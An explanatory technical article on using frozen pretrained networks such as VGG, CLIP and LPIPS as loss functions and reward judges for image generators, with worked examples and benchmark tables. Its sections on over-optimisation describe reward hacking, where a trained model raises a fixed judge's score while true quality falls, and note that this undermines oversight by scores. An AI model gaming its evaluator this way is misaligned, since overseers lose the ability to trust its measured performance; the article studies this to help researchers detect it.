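# Frozen pretrained networks as judges in training: perceptual losses, CLIP scores and inherited errors

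## How a fixed network can teach another network

A frozen judge is a neural network that has finished training and scores the outputs of a second network while that second network learns. Training adjusts the second network, called the trained model, to improve its scores, and leaves the judge unchanged. Researchers began using frozen judges in the mid-2010s to train image-processing networks that enlarge photographs or repaint them in an artist's style. They now also use them to tune text-to-image generators and to reward simulated robots. Because the score guides the training, errors in the judge can cause errors in the trained model.

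### Weights, features and gradients

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer outputs the result. What a layer computes depends on its parameters, which consist of weights and biases, though most people call both "weights". The outputs of the inner layers are the network's features. Some networks also condense a whole image or text into a single vector, called an embedding.

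Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad. A forward pass computes the output and its loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and finds the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each weight then takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

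The loss falls over many thousands of such steps. A reward is a loss with the sign flipped, so higher is better and the weights move up the gradient.

### VGG, CLIP and diffusion models

An image classifier takes a photograph and picks a label from a fixed list. Much of the early work with frozen judges used VGG, a classifier introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) and trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its layers slide filters of 3 by 3 pixels across a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Two successive layers respond to a 5-by-5 patch and three to a 7-by-7 patch, so deeper features depend on larger areas. The network halves the height and width of its grid five times, from 224 to 7 on a side, while the number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 512. The 16-layer version has 138 million weights. Anyone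 using VGG as a judge can ignore the final label and use the features from the middle layers. Simonyan and Zisserman found that VGG's features also worked well on other image collections with only a linear classifier on top, and they publicly released their best models.

CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for a text. They trained the pair on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet, so that an image and its own text end up with similar embeddings. The CLIP score measures this similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP has no fixed list of labels. Its text network accepts any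 short passage of English, so almost any description can serve as a criterion without new training. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known classifier, on the ImageNet test without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train ResNet-50. CLIP's weights are also public.

A diffusion model is usually the network on the receiving end of the score. It makes an image by removing noise from random input over many steps, a method that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, brought to high image quality. To train one, a researcher takes a real image x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and asks the network to predict the noise from the mixture

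xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε,

where a larger t means less image and more noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. To generate, the finished network starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. A text-to-image model also receives a prompt at every step. Nothing in this loss asks whether the picture is attractive or fits the prompt well. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, point to this gap: a faithful model of the images on the web reproduces their variety, and many users want something better looking than that. A frozen judge supplies the missing preference in a second round of training, known as fine-tuning.

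### The general form

Write G for the trained model, θ for its weights and J for the frozen judge. G receives an input x, which may be a blurred photograph, a prompt or plain noise, and produces an output G_θ(x). J turns that output into features, an embedding or a single number. A loss L compares the result with a reference r, if there is one. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss smallest:

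θ* = argmin over θ of the average of L( J(G_θ(x)), r )

The minimisation is over θ alone. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) gave an early version for images in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, which sums several such losses and uses VGG as the fixed "loss network". Clark and colleagues state the same idea for diffusion models as maximising a reward, averaged over prompts and the initial random noise.

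Newcomers often suppose that a frozen network must block the gradient. It does not. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for θ is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂J × ∂J/∂G × ∂G/∂θ

The middle factor describes how the judge's result responds to small changes in the output. Computing it uses the judge's weights as constants, without changing them. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False*, the backward pass runs through frozen models to any earlier weights that still need a gradient, and the frozen weights store none. One could even freeze every network in the chain and still obtain a gradient for the input image. For judges that provide no usable gradient, a policy gradient method can work from the score alone.

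### A two-pixel example

In a minimal example, an image has two pixels, which serve as the weights θ. It starts at (1, 1), and the target is (3, 3). The judge computes a single feature, twice the first pixel.

The starting image has a feature of 2 and the target has a feature of 6, so the loss, which is the squared difference, is 16. The gradient for the first pixel is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the pixel rises by 1.6 to 2.6. Its feature is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.8² = 0.64. One more step brings the pixel to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03.

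The second pixel stays at 1 however long the training runs, because the feature does not depend on it and so its gradient is zero. The judge's loss still falls to zero, while the squared error on the pixels falls from 8 to 4 and stays there. The judge assigns zero loss to (3, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 500), because all three images have the same feature. Real judges compute thousands or millions of features, and the differences they miss are much harder to find than an ignored pixel, but the mechanism is the same.

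### Why researchers freeze the judge

The plainest reason to reuse a trained network is that it saves computing time. Simonyan and Zisserman report that training one VGG network took two to three weeks on four graphics processors. Johnson and colleagues needed about four hours on one processor to train a style network against the finished VGG. Their training was so short partly because VGG had already learned about objects and textures from 1.3 million labelled photographs, and this learning could be reused for a task that has no labels of its own.

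A training run may need scores for hundreds of thousands of outputs, too many for people to rate individually. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues used scores from LLaVA, a pretrained model that reads both images and text, to improve the fit between images and prompts without human annotations. A model trained to predict human preferences does need a set of people's choices to learn from, but it can then score any number of new images without collecting more.

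A fixed judge also gives the trained model a stable target, because the same image gets the same score throughout training. *SegDAC* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system, gives a similar reason for freezing the network that supplies the system's visual features: updating everything together would be too slow and possibly unstable. That network handles perception and doesn't judge, so the comparison is loose. But the paper also notes that features learned for one purpose may not match the goal of a new task, and this drawback applies to frozen judges too.

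Unlike a frozen judge, the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, keeps learning while it trains another network. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Training alternates between one or more updates that make the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones and one update that makes the generator's images harder to tell from real ones. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator assigns every image a probability of one half. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, since the generator may then give nearly the same output for many different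 inputs.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes the limiting case, in which the best generator against a fixed discriminator puts all its probability on the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. A discriminator that keeps learning lowers its rating of that image at the next update, so the generator has to change its output. How far this applies to frozen judges depends on the reference r. If each input has its own target image, the best output differs from input to input, and a generator that always made the same picture would score badly. A judge that rates only beauty has no target image to compare against. When Clark and colleagues maximised an aesthetic score, their diffusion models first improved but eventually produced very similar high-scoring images.

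Training a discriminator alongside the generator causes other problems. Metz and colleagues describe generators and discriminators that oscillate without settling, cases where one becomes so strong that the other can't learn anything useful from it, and training that works only in a narrow range of settings. Some recent systems take a middle course between a frozen judge and one that learns throughout training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, start from PickScore, a pretrained model of human preference, and retrain its last two visual layers when generated images begin to outscore high-quality reference images on average. They report that most current reinforcement learning for image generation still relies on pretrained preference models.

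### What the score measures, and when it stops measuring it

Frozen judges for images mostly give one of three kinds of score. A perceptual loss measures how far the output's features are from those of a target image. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. A preference model, trained on people's actual choices, predicts which image people would choose, and many of these models are modified versions of CLIP. A target image specifies almost everything the features capture, while a caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves most of the picture open, and a prediction of human taste may leave even more open. This freedom lets the trained model improve in ways nobody specified, but it also leaves more room for outputs that score well for bad reasons.

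Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output. Many papers call it reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the effect in language models and treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Formal definitions differ on where over-optimisation begins. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the judge's score strictly lowers true quality. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, has a stricter definition, under which a model that maximises the judge's score must end up worse than the model training started from.

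A small change to the two-pixel example produces both. Suppose the trained model has one weight θ, which sets the first pixel to θ and the second to 1.5 − θ/2, so that raising the first pixel lowers the second. At θ = 1 the image is still (1, 1), its true squared error is 8, and the judge's gradient is −16. One step takes θ to 2.6 and cuts the judge's loss by 96 per cent, from 16 to 0.64, but the image is now (2.6, 0.2) and its true error is again 8. Smaller steps would have passed through the lowest true error, 7.2, at θ = 1.8. Beyond that point, the model is over-optimised in Aouad and colleagues' sense. At θ = 3 the judge's loss is zero and the true error is 9, worse than at the start, which also meets the stricter test. The blind spot only left an error uncorrected in the first version of the example, but here it does damage because the weight that improves the score also changes the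 second pixel, which the score ignores. Networks with millions of shared weights have many such links.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if every possible randomised way of behaving is allowed, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the two rewards is constant. A judge that is roughly right is therefore not necessarily safe to maximise without limit. The theorem does not establish whether, or how soon, a given training run will reach behaviour that raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

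This matters for oversight because a fixed judge's score may stop being informative once someone trains a model to raise it. A CLIP score may be informative about ordinary photographs and their captions, but training searches for whatever outputs raise the score, and these may not resemble anything on which people have checked the judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the usual reward function as a static object that cannot respond when a capable system games it. The paper also notes that fixing a reward in advance can help, because a system able to influence its own reward cannot corrupt one that has stopped learning. However, a fixed reward also cannot learn from new cases, including those in which it was wrong.

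Evidence from image generators suggests that a judge's scores can stop tracking image quality in practice. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared rewards for aesthetics, human preference and fit to the prompt, and found that images with unrealistic artifacts scored highly under all of them. Detecting this problem requires human ratings or a held-out judge that was not used in training, because the training judge's scores rise whether or not the images improve.

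## Perceptual losses: comparing images by a frozen network's features

### Why pixel losses give blurry images

The simplest way to compare an output with a target image is to average the squared differences between corresponding pixels. This pixel loss can differ greatly from how similar the images look to people. Johnson and colleagues give the example of two identical images, one shifted by a single pixel, which look the same but can have a large pixel loss between them.

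Shifting an image by one pixel can make its mean squared error large. Suppose a row of four target pixels alternates between black and white, with values 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one pixel, the row is 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel is wrong by 1, so the loss is 1, the highest possible value. A plain grey row, with 0.5 everywhere, is wrong by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its loss is 0.25, even though the stripes are gone.

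The same arithmetic produces blur when a task has several possible answers. A small, blurred photograph could have come from many sharp ones. Suppose the two striped rows are equally likely originals. A network that outputs either of them is right half the time, so its average loss is 0.5. Grey has a loss of 0.25 in both cases, so training pushes the network towards grey. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability, and an average of many sharp images is usually blurry.

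A pixel loss also weights every part of the picture equally. Agarwal, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation*, illustrate this with a photograph of three aeroplanes in a cloudy sky. They added noise to one patch containing a subject and to another with only cloud. The pixel distance was the same for both, although a viewer would care only about the damage to the subject.

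### The feature loss

A perceptual loss compares features instead of pixels. Johnson and colleagues write it as

ℓ_feat(ŷ, y) = ‖φⱼ(ŷ) − φⱼ(y)‖² / (Cⱼ Hⱼ Wⱼ)

Here ŷ is the output, y is the target and φ is the frozen network, which in the paper's experiments was the 16-layer VGG. The features φⱼ(y) at layer j form a stack of Cⱼ grids called channels, each Hⱼ numbers high and Wⱼ numbers wide. Each channel holds one filter's responses at every position in the image. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences, and dividing by Cⱼ Hⱼ Wⱼ, the number of features, gives the average.

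Suppose the frozen network in the striped example computes only the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. Both striped rows then have the features 1, 1, 1, and the grey row has 0, 0, 0. The feature loss is 0 between the two striped rows and 1 between the grey row and either of them. Training on this loss therefore favours either striped row over their grey average. However, the loss is the same wherever the stripes begin, so it cannot correct an error in their position.

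Real networks lose information of this kind gradually from layer to layer. Johnson and colleagues, following work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, adjusted the pixels of an image until its features at one VGG layer matched those of a target photograph. Matching an early layer produced images that people could hardly tell from the target. Matching a later layer preserved the content and overall layout, but not the colours, textures or exact shapes.

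### Gram matrices and style

Transferring an artist's style needs a different comparison, because a photograph of a harbour should take on the colours and brushwork of a painting without copying where the painter put things. Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge solved this with the Gram matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of channels responds together:

Gⱼ(x)_{c,c′} = (1 / Cⱼ Hⱼ Wⱼ) × Σ_h Σ_w φⱼ(x)_{h,w,c} × φⱼ(x)_{h,w,c′}

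The indices h and w run over the rows and columns of the feature grid, and c and c′ are two channels. At every position the formula multiplies the response of one channel by the response of the other, and then it adds up the products. The style loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of two such matrices:

ℓ_style(ŷ, y) = ‖Gⱼ(ŷ) − Gⱼ(y)‖²

Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to yellow and one that responds to swirls, and only two positions, left and right. On the left, yellow is 1 and swirl is 2. On the right, yellow is 3 and swirl is 0. There are four features in all, so each sum is divided by 4:

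- yellow with yellow: (1×1 + 3×3) / 4 = 2.5
- yellow with swirl: (1×2 + 3×0) / 4 = 0.5
- swirl with swirl: (2×2 + 0×0) / 4 = 1

Swapping the left and right halves of the image puts the same products in the opposite order, so the Gram matrix is unchanged and the style loss is 0. The feature loss between the two versions is 4, because each of the four feature values changes by 2. If only the swirls change sides, yellow and swirl both respond on the right, and their shared entry rises from 0.5 to 1.5. That entry occurs twice in the matrix, so the style loss is 2. The Gram matrix therefore depends on which features occur together, but not on where they occur.

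The Gram matrix keeps some information about arrangement, since each feature summarises a patch of the image and the patches grow with depth. Johnson and colleagues observed that matching the Gram matrices of later layers transferred larger structures from the style image. The matrix has one row and one column per channel regardless of image size, so the painting and the photograph can have different dimensions.

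### From one image at a time to a trained network

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published their style transfer method in 2015 as *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. It trains no second network. The pixels of the output image take the place of the weights θ, and an optimiser changes them step by step until the image has the content of the photograph and the style of the painting. In the version that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, the image starts as random noise and the optimiser minimises

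λ_c ℓ_feat + λ_s ℓ_style + λ_TV ℓ_TV

The three λ values set the weight of each term. The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the result smooth. A satisfactory image usually took up to 500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through VGG, and every new photograph meant starting again.

Johnson and colleagues kept the loss and trained a network to minimise it for any photograph. They trained one network for each style on about 80,000 photographs. The finished network processes a photograph in a single forward pass, without VGG. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels this took 0.05 seconds, about a thousand times faster than the 54.85 seconds taken by 500 steps of optimisation.

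That ratio compares results with unequal losses. The network's images reached about the same loss as 50 to 100 steps of optimisation, and the network is roughly 100 to 200 times faster than running that many steps. The two methods produced similar-looking pictures, although the network sometimes repeated a pattern, such as the yellow blotches in its images in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

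The preprint of the paper gives an early example of how a judge's training can affect the model trained against it. In a stylised beach scene, the people remained clear while the background was warped beyond recognition. In a picture of a cat, the face was preserved but not the body. Johnson and colleagues suggested that VGG has features for people and animals because its training photographs contained them, and that a network trained to preserve VGG's features therefore preserves those subjects best. They based this on a few pictures and did not test it with a judge trained on other subjects.

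### Super-resolution with a feature loss

Super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image and filling in the missing detail, allows a more direct comparison because the original large image is available as a target. Johnson and colleagues trained two networks with the same design, data and procedure, one to minimise pixel loss and the other to minimise feature loss at an early VGG layer. They also tested bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for enlarging images, and SRCNN, a leading three-layer network trained on pixel loss.

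The table reports each method's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the pixel loss converted to decibels, and its structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Higher is better for both. Set5, Set14 and BSD100 are standard collections of test images.

| Test set and enlargement | Bicubic | SRCNN | Pixel loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
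| Set5, 4× | 28.43 / 0.811 | 30.48 / 0.863 | 28.40 / 0.821 | 27.09 / 0.768 |
| Set14, 4× | 25.99 / 0.730 | 27.49 / 0.750 | 25.75 / 0.699 | 24.99 / 0.673 |
| BSD100, 4× | 25.96 / 0.682 | 26.90 / 0.710 | 25.91 / 0.668 | 24.95 / 0.632 |
| Set5, 8× | 23.80 / 0.646 | – | 24.77 / 0.686 | 23.26 / 0.706 |
| Set14, 8× | 22.37 / 0.552 | – | 23.02 / 0.579 | 21.64 / 0.584 |
| BSD100, 8× | 22.11 / 0.532 | – | 22.54 / 0.553 | 21.35 / 0.547 |

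The feature loss has the lowest PSNR in every row, below even bicubic interpolation. This is expected, since PSNR measures exactly what the pixel-loss network was trained to improve. But when five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair of fourfold enlargements from BSD100, most of them preferred the feature loss to SRCNN on 96 per cent of the images.

The 96 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of the loss, because SRCNN also differs from the feature-loss network in size, training data and length of training. The fair comparison is with the matched pixel-loss network, and the evidence for it consists of example images. The feature loss gave sharper eyelashes and clearer horses' legs but left the background trees soft, so it was not sharpening indiscriminately. It also added a faint grid pattern. Johnson and colleagues found similar patterns when they optimised an image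 directly against VGG, without a second network, which suggests that the loss causes them. The distortions grew worse with later layers, so they chose an early one.

### LPIPS and human judgements of similarity

VGG was trained to name objects, and nothing in that training required its features to match people's judgments of which images look alike. Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues tested how well they match in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), now the most common ready-made perceptual loss. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset behind LPIPS, which contains 197,000 image patches of 64 by 64 pixels and versions of them distorted by, for example, blurring, recolouring and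 imperfect enlargement. In one part, people saw an original patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. In another, they saw two patches briefly and decided whether the patches were the same.

The LPIPS distance between images x and x₀ adds up weighted feature differences over several layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₙ (1 / HₙWₙ) × Σ_h Σ_w Σ_c w_{n,c} × (z_{n,h,w,c} − z⁰_{n,h,w,c})²

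The index n runs over layers, and z and z⁰ are the features of the two images. Before comparing them, LPIPS scales the vector of channels at each position to length 1, so that positions with strong responses don't dominate the sum. Each channel also has its own weight w_{n,c}. Calibration leaves the network frozen and fits only these weights so that the distance predicts people's choices, which means that channels that matter little to human viewers can get low weights.

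A distance's score on each two-way choice is the share of people who made the same choice. If 80 per cent of people chose the first version, a distance scores 0.8 for putting that version closer and 0.2 for putting the second closer. Even a perfect distance therefore scores below 1 on average unless people always agree.

Calibration mattered less than the name suggests. According to Pihlgren and colleagues, features from networks trained only to classify photographs came close to human performance on this dataset, and training on the human judgements improved on this only marginally, if at all.

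### Which networks make good judges

For years most researchers used VGG because earlier papers had used it. Pihlgren and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They took 14 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, and extracted features from each at four depths, which gave 56 possible judges. They tested these in four applications:

- agreement with human similarity judgements, using the dataset behind LPIPS;
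- super-resolution, using the set-up of Johnson and colleagues;
- tracing roads in aerial photographs;
- training autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. Here the score was how well a small classifier could work from the compressed version.

The table shows some of the average ranks, where 1 is best and 14 is worst, with each network at its best layer.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Similarity | Super-resolution | Roads | Autoencoders | Overall |
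|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 7.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 4.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 3.5 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 78.6% | 12.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.4% | 4.5 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
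| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 10.8 |

The three plain VGG networks came first overall. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well a network worked as a judge. The most accurate classifier, EfficientNet-B7, ranked near the middle, while SqueezeNet, one of the least accurate, was the best judge for super-resolution. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network, since the worst network at its best layer did about as well as the best network at its worst layer.

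Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using their average and spread over a batch of images, is one possible reason for the differences. VGG-16 ranked third without it and near the bottom with it. But the normalised version was also trained differently, with a larger learning rate, so either change could be responsible. AlexNet also lacks batch normalisation, and its rank was only average.

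The best layer seems to depend on what the task requires. For super-resolution it was usually the earliest of the four. The small input image already shows the overall structure, so the network mainly has to add fine detail, which early layers respond to. But part of this result may come from the measurement. Pihlgren and colleagues scored super-resolution by PSNR and SSIM, which both compare local, low-level differences, as early layers do. They also used PSNR to decide which version of each network to keep, because some networks in early trials had collapsed and produced black images. The judges that agreed best with people about enlarged images were not the ones that did best on PSNR and SSIM.

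The best layer may also depend on how similar the task's images are to the judge's training data. In the autoencoder tests, the last layer was usually best for photographs of animals and vehicles drawn from ImageNet. For close-ups of house numbers, which look unlike ImageNet photographs, a middle layer was usually better. This fits the idea that late layers specialise in the classes a network was trained on, though two datasets are too few to establish it.

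Specialisation could also explain why accuracy is a poor guide. When researchers reuse a network for a new classification task, they normally train at least one new layer on top, which can learn to ignore unhelpful features. A plain feature loss has no such layer, so every feature counts, relevant or not. Kumar and colleagues had earlier examined several thousand networks and found that agreement with human similarity judgements rose with ImageNet accuracy up to a point, then fell. With only 14 architectures, Pihlgren and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute the same pattern for training losses. They also found that a judge's rank in one application did not predict its rank in another, and they recommend trying several layers of a plain VGG first.

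### Perceptual losses in diffusion models

VGG has only seen photographs, so comparing two half-noisy images by its features makes little sense. A diffusion model spends most of its training on such images, but its prediction at any step also implies an estimate of the finished picture. Many recent generators use a variant called flow matching, in which the shares of the image x₀ and the noise ε add up to 1:

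xₜ = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ ε,

where σ runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, and subtracting σ times the velocity from the mixture gives the estimated clean image:

x̂₀ = xₜ − σ v

A perceptual loss can compare this estimate with the real image x₀. At high noise, though, almost any picture could have produced the mixture, so the estimate is a blurred average of many possibilities. In *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the estimate while generating images for 1,000 prompts. The overall structure had largely settled by the time noise fell to about 65 per cent of the mixture, but fine detail remained incomplete almost to the end. A loss that rewards detail before the structure settles may add detail to shapes that will still change. Many systems therefore switch the loss off above a chosen noise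 level.

Pixel MeanFlow, described in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), turns noise into an image in one step. It works directly on pixels, whereas most generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and need a separate decoder to turn it into a picture. Its training adds a perceptual loss to the usual one, but only when the noise level σ is at most 0.8, or 0.6 in longer runs that use more noise. On ImageNet, adding LPIPS lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 9.56 to 5.62. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Adding a second judge based on ConvNeXt V2, a newer image network, lowered it to 3.53. FID uses the features of a network trained on ImageNet, as VGG was, so part of this gain may come from similarity between the judge and the measure.

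In 2026, Zehong Ma, Ruihan Xu and Shiliang Zhang introduced PixelGen, another generator that works directly on pixels. It adds two perceptual losses to the usual one. LPIPS covers local texture, and the other loss uses DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. Agarwal and colleagues describe the DINOv2 loss as measuring the angle between feature vectors, as a CLIP score does, instead of their squared difference.

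### Perceptual Flow Matching

A generator that takes many small steps can correct a blurred early estimate, but one that takes only a few has little chance to. To address this, *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual squared-error loss altogether. Its models work on latents, so a pretrained decoder first turns the estimate into an image, and the loss then compares a frozen network's features for that image with those for the real one. The formula for the loss contains no noise cut-off, which suits the paper's aim because squared error favours blurred averages most strongly at high noise.

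To measure how strongly a judge penalises such averages, they take two real images a and b and a blurred average m, and compute

R = 2 d(m, a) / d(b, a),

where d is the distance between the judge's features. If m lies exactly halfway between a and b, ordinary pixel distance gives R = 1. A higher value means that the judge puts the average further from the real images than its position halfway between them would suggest. In the striped example, the feature distance between the two striped rows is 0 and the grey row is some way from both, so R is infinite.

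For photographs of faces, Zhao and colleagues used the average of 100 similar faces as m. R was 1.59 for the latents of Stable Diffusion 3, the generator they retrained, and between 1.90 and 2.03 for the features of VGG, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt and SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. They report that a judge's R closely matches the quality of the images from a generator trained with it, but this is hard to establish with so few judges. ConvNeXt had the highest R and gave the best results. However, of the four pretrained judges they trained with individually, VGG had the second-highest R but led to the lowest score from HPSv3, a model of human preference.

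Their evidence that the judge needs training is stronger. Using a transformer with random weights as the judge produced blurred images and an HPSv3 score of −9.49, compared with 5.06 to 10.17 for the pretrained networks. A random network also transforms images in a complicated, non-linear way, so complexity alone cannot explain the benefit. A pixel loss on the decoded pictures still gave blurry results, so decoding the estimate was not enough either.

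The depth of the features mattered here too. Early DINOv2 layers gave blurrier images because their features are still close to pixels. The deepest layers alone lost fine appearance and tended to produce a few fixed kinds of output, so Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss over several layers. In the super-resolution tests, by contrast, early layers were usually best. The input determines much more of the output in super-resolution, where a small photograph fixes the layout of the enlarged one, than it does when the input is mostly noise.

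With eight steps, the retrained Stable Diffusion 3 reached an FID of 33.93 and an HPSv3 score of 11.42. Two established methods for shortening generation, also trained for 1,000 training steps, had FIDs of 34.18 and 36.16 and HPSv3 scores of 9.19 and 10.19. The original model, using 50 steps, had a better FID (28.26) and matched the prompts more closely, but its HPSv3 score was lower (10.90). With only one or two steps, the new method produced noticeably blurred images.

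### A loss learned from captions

VGG learned from labels and DINOv2 from images alone, while Agarwal and colleagues used captions to train a perceptual loss. They trained an encoder called LILIE together with a model that reads images and writes text. They added noise to the encoder's output, and the text model had to produce the image's caption from the noisy result. The encoder therefore had to make the information relevant to the caption stand out from the noise. They then discarded the text model, froze the encoder and used the squared difference between two encoded images as a loss.

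LILIE's output can be turned back into the original image exactly, unlike the features of VGG or DINOv2. Two different images therefore can't have the same encoding, and the loss is zero only if every pixel is right. This removes blind spots where a difference between images has no effect on the loss, though some differences can still have very little effect.

The table shows results for a generator with 1.1 billion weights that works directly on pixels. The measure is a Fréchet distance computed from DINOv2 features, and lower is better.

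| Training loss | After 390,600 steps | After 781,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 66.84 | 49.20 |
| LILIE | 55.78 | – |
| LPIPS | 158.45 | – |
| DINOv2 | 3,124.01 | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 3,161.15 | – |
| Pixel + LILIE | 53.01 | 40.18 |
| Pixel + SigLIP 2 | 52.55 | 40.27 |
| Pixel + LPIPS | 48.65 | 39.35 |
| Pixel + DINOv2 | 47.88 | 38.29 |

The established judges failed when used without a pixel loss, and DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 failed completely. The generator trained with DINOv2 was also evaluated with features from the DINOv2 family. Its precision, the share of its images that fall among real ones in DINOv2's feature space, was 0.987, higher than for any of the successful models. Its recall, the share of real images that its outputs cover, was zero, so precision alone would have made the training look successful.

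This seems to conflict with Perceptual Flow Matching, which works without a pixel loss. The most likely reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues started from a trained generator and passed its output through a decoder that had already learned to produce realistic pictures. Agarwal and colleagues trained from scratch on raw pixels, with nothing else to keep the output close to a real image. Neither group tested this explanation.

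Combined with a pixel loss, LILIE helped, but LPIPS and DINOv2 each helped more. The DINOv2 result is hard to interpret because the measure also uses DINOv2. LPIPS does not have this problem, and its VGG network was trained on only 1.28 million images, compared with 100 million for LILIE. Captions do contribute something. When Agarwal and colleagues trained an encoder on random words instead of real captions, a smaller generator scored 82.06, slightly worse than its 80.24 with pixel loss alone and much worse than its 65.86 with the encoder trained on real captions. But the results give no reason to think that captions make a better judge than labels.

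### Perceptual loss against adversarial training

Lin and colleagues found a case where perceptual losses did harm. They took DeCo, an already trained generator that works directly on pixels, and trained it further in three ways: with its original loss alone, with LPIPS and DINO losses added at PixelGen's settings, and with a discriminator added, as in a GAN. TOPIQ and MANIQA estimate an image's quality without a reference image, and the DPG score measures how well images follow detailed prompts.

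| Further training of DeCo | TOPIQ (higher is better) | MANIQA (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | DPG score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 0.711 | 0.636 | 33.3 | 81.6 |
| With perceptual losses | 0.749 | 0.661 | 34.1 | 81.4 |
| With a discriminator | 0.768 | 0.712 | 28.6 | 83.3 |

The perceptual losses raised both quality scores, but the generated images as a set moved further from real ones and matched their prompts slightly less well. The images became sharper, but their contrast fell from 0.240 to 0.210 and a measure of their colourfulness fell from 0.260 to 0.221. The discriminator left both almost unchanged. Real photographs had a TOPIQ score of only 0.57, lower than the images from any of the three models, so a higher TOPIQ score does not mean a more realistic picture.

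FID and prompt matching worsened only slightly, and only one set of loss weights, borrowed from another model, was tested. PixelGen gives some support for this result, since further training with perceptual losses lowered its DPG score from 79.4 to 77.8, whereas a discriminator raised it to 80.8. The difference from the earlier successes may be partly due to the stage of training. Pixel MeanFlow and the generators of Agarwal and colleagues used perceptual losses from the start, when there was much left to learn, whereas DeCo had already converged. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of adding LPIPS to the pixel loss fell from 18 points to 10 when training lasted twice as long.

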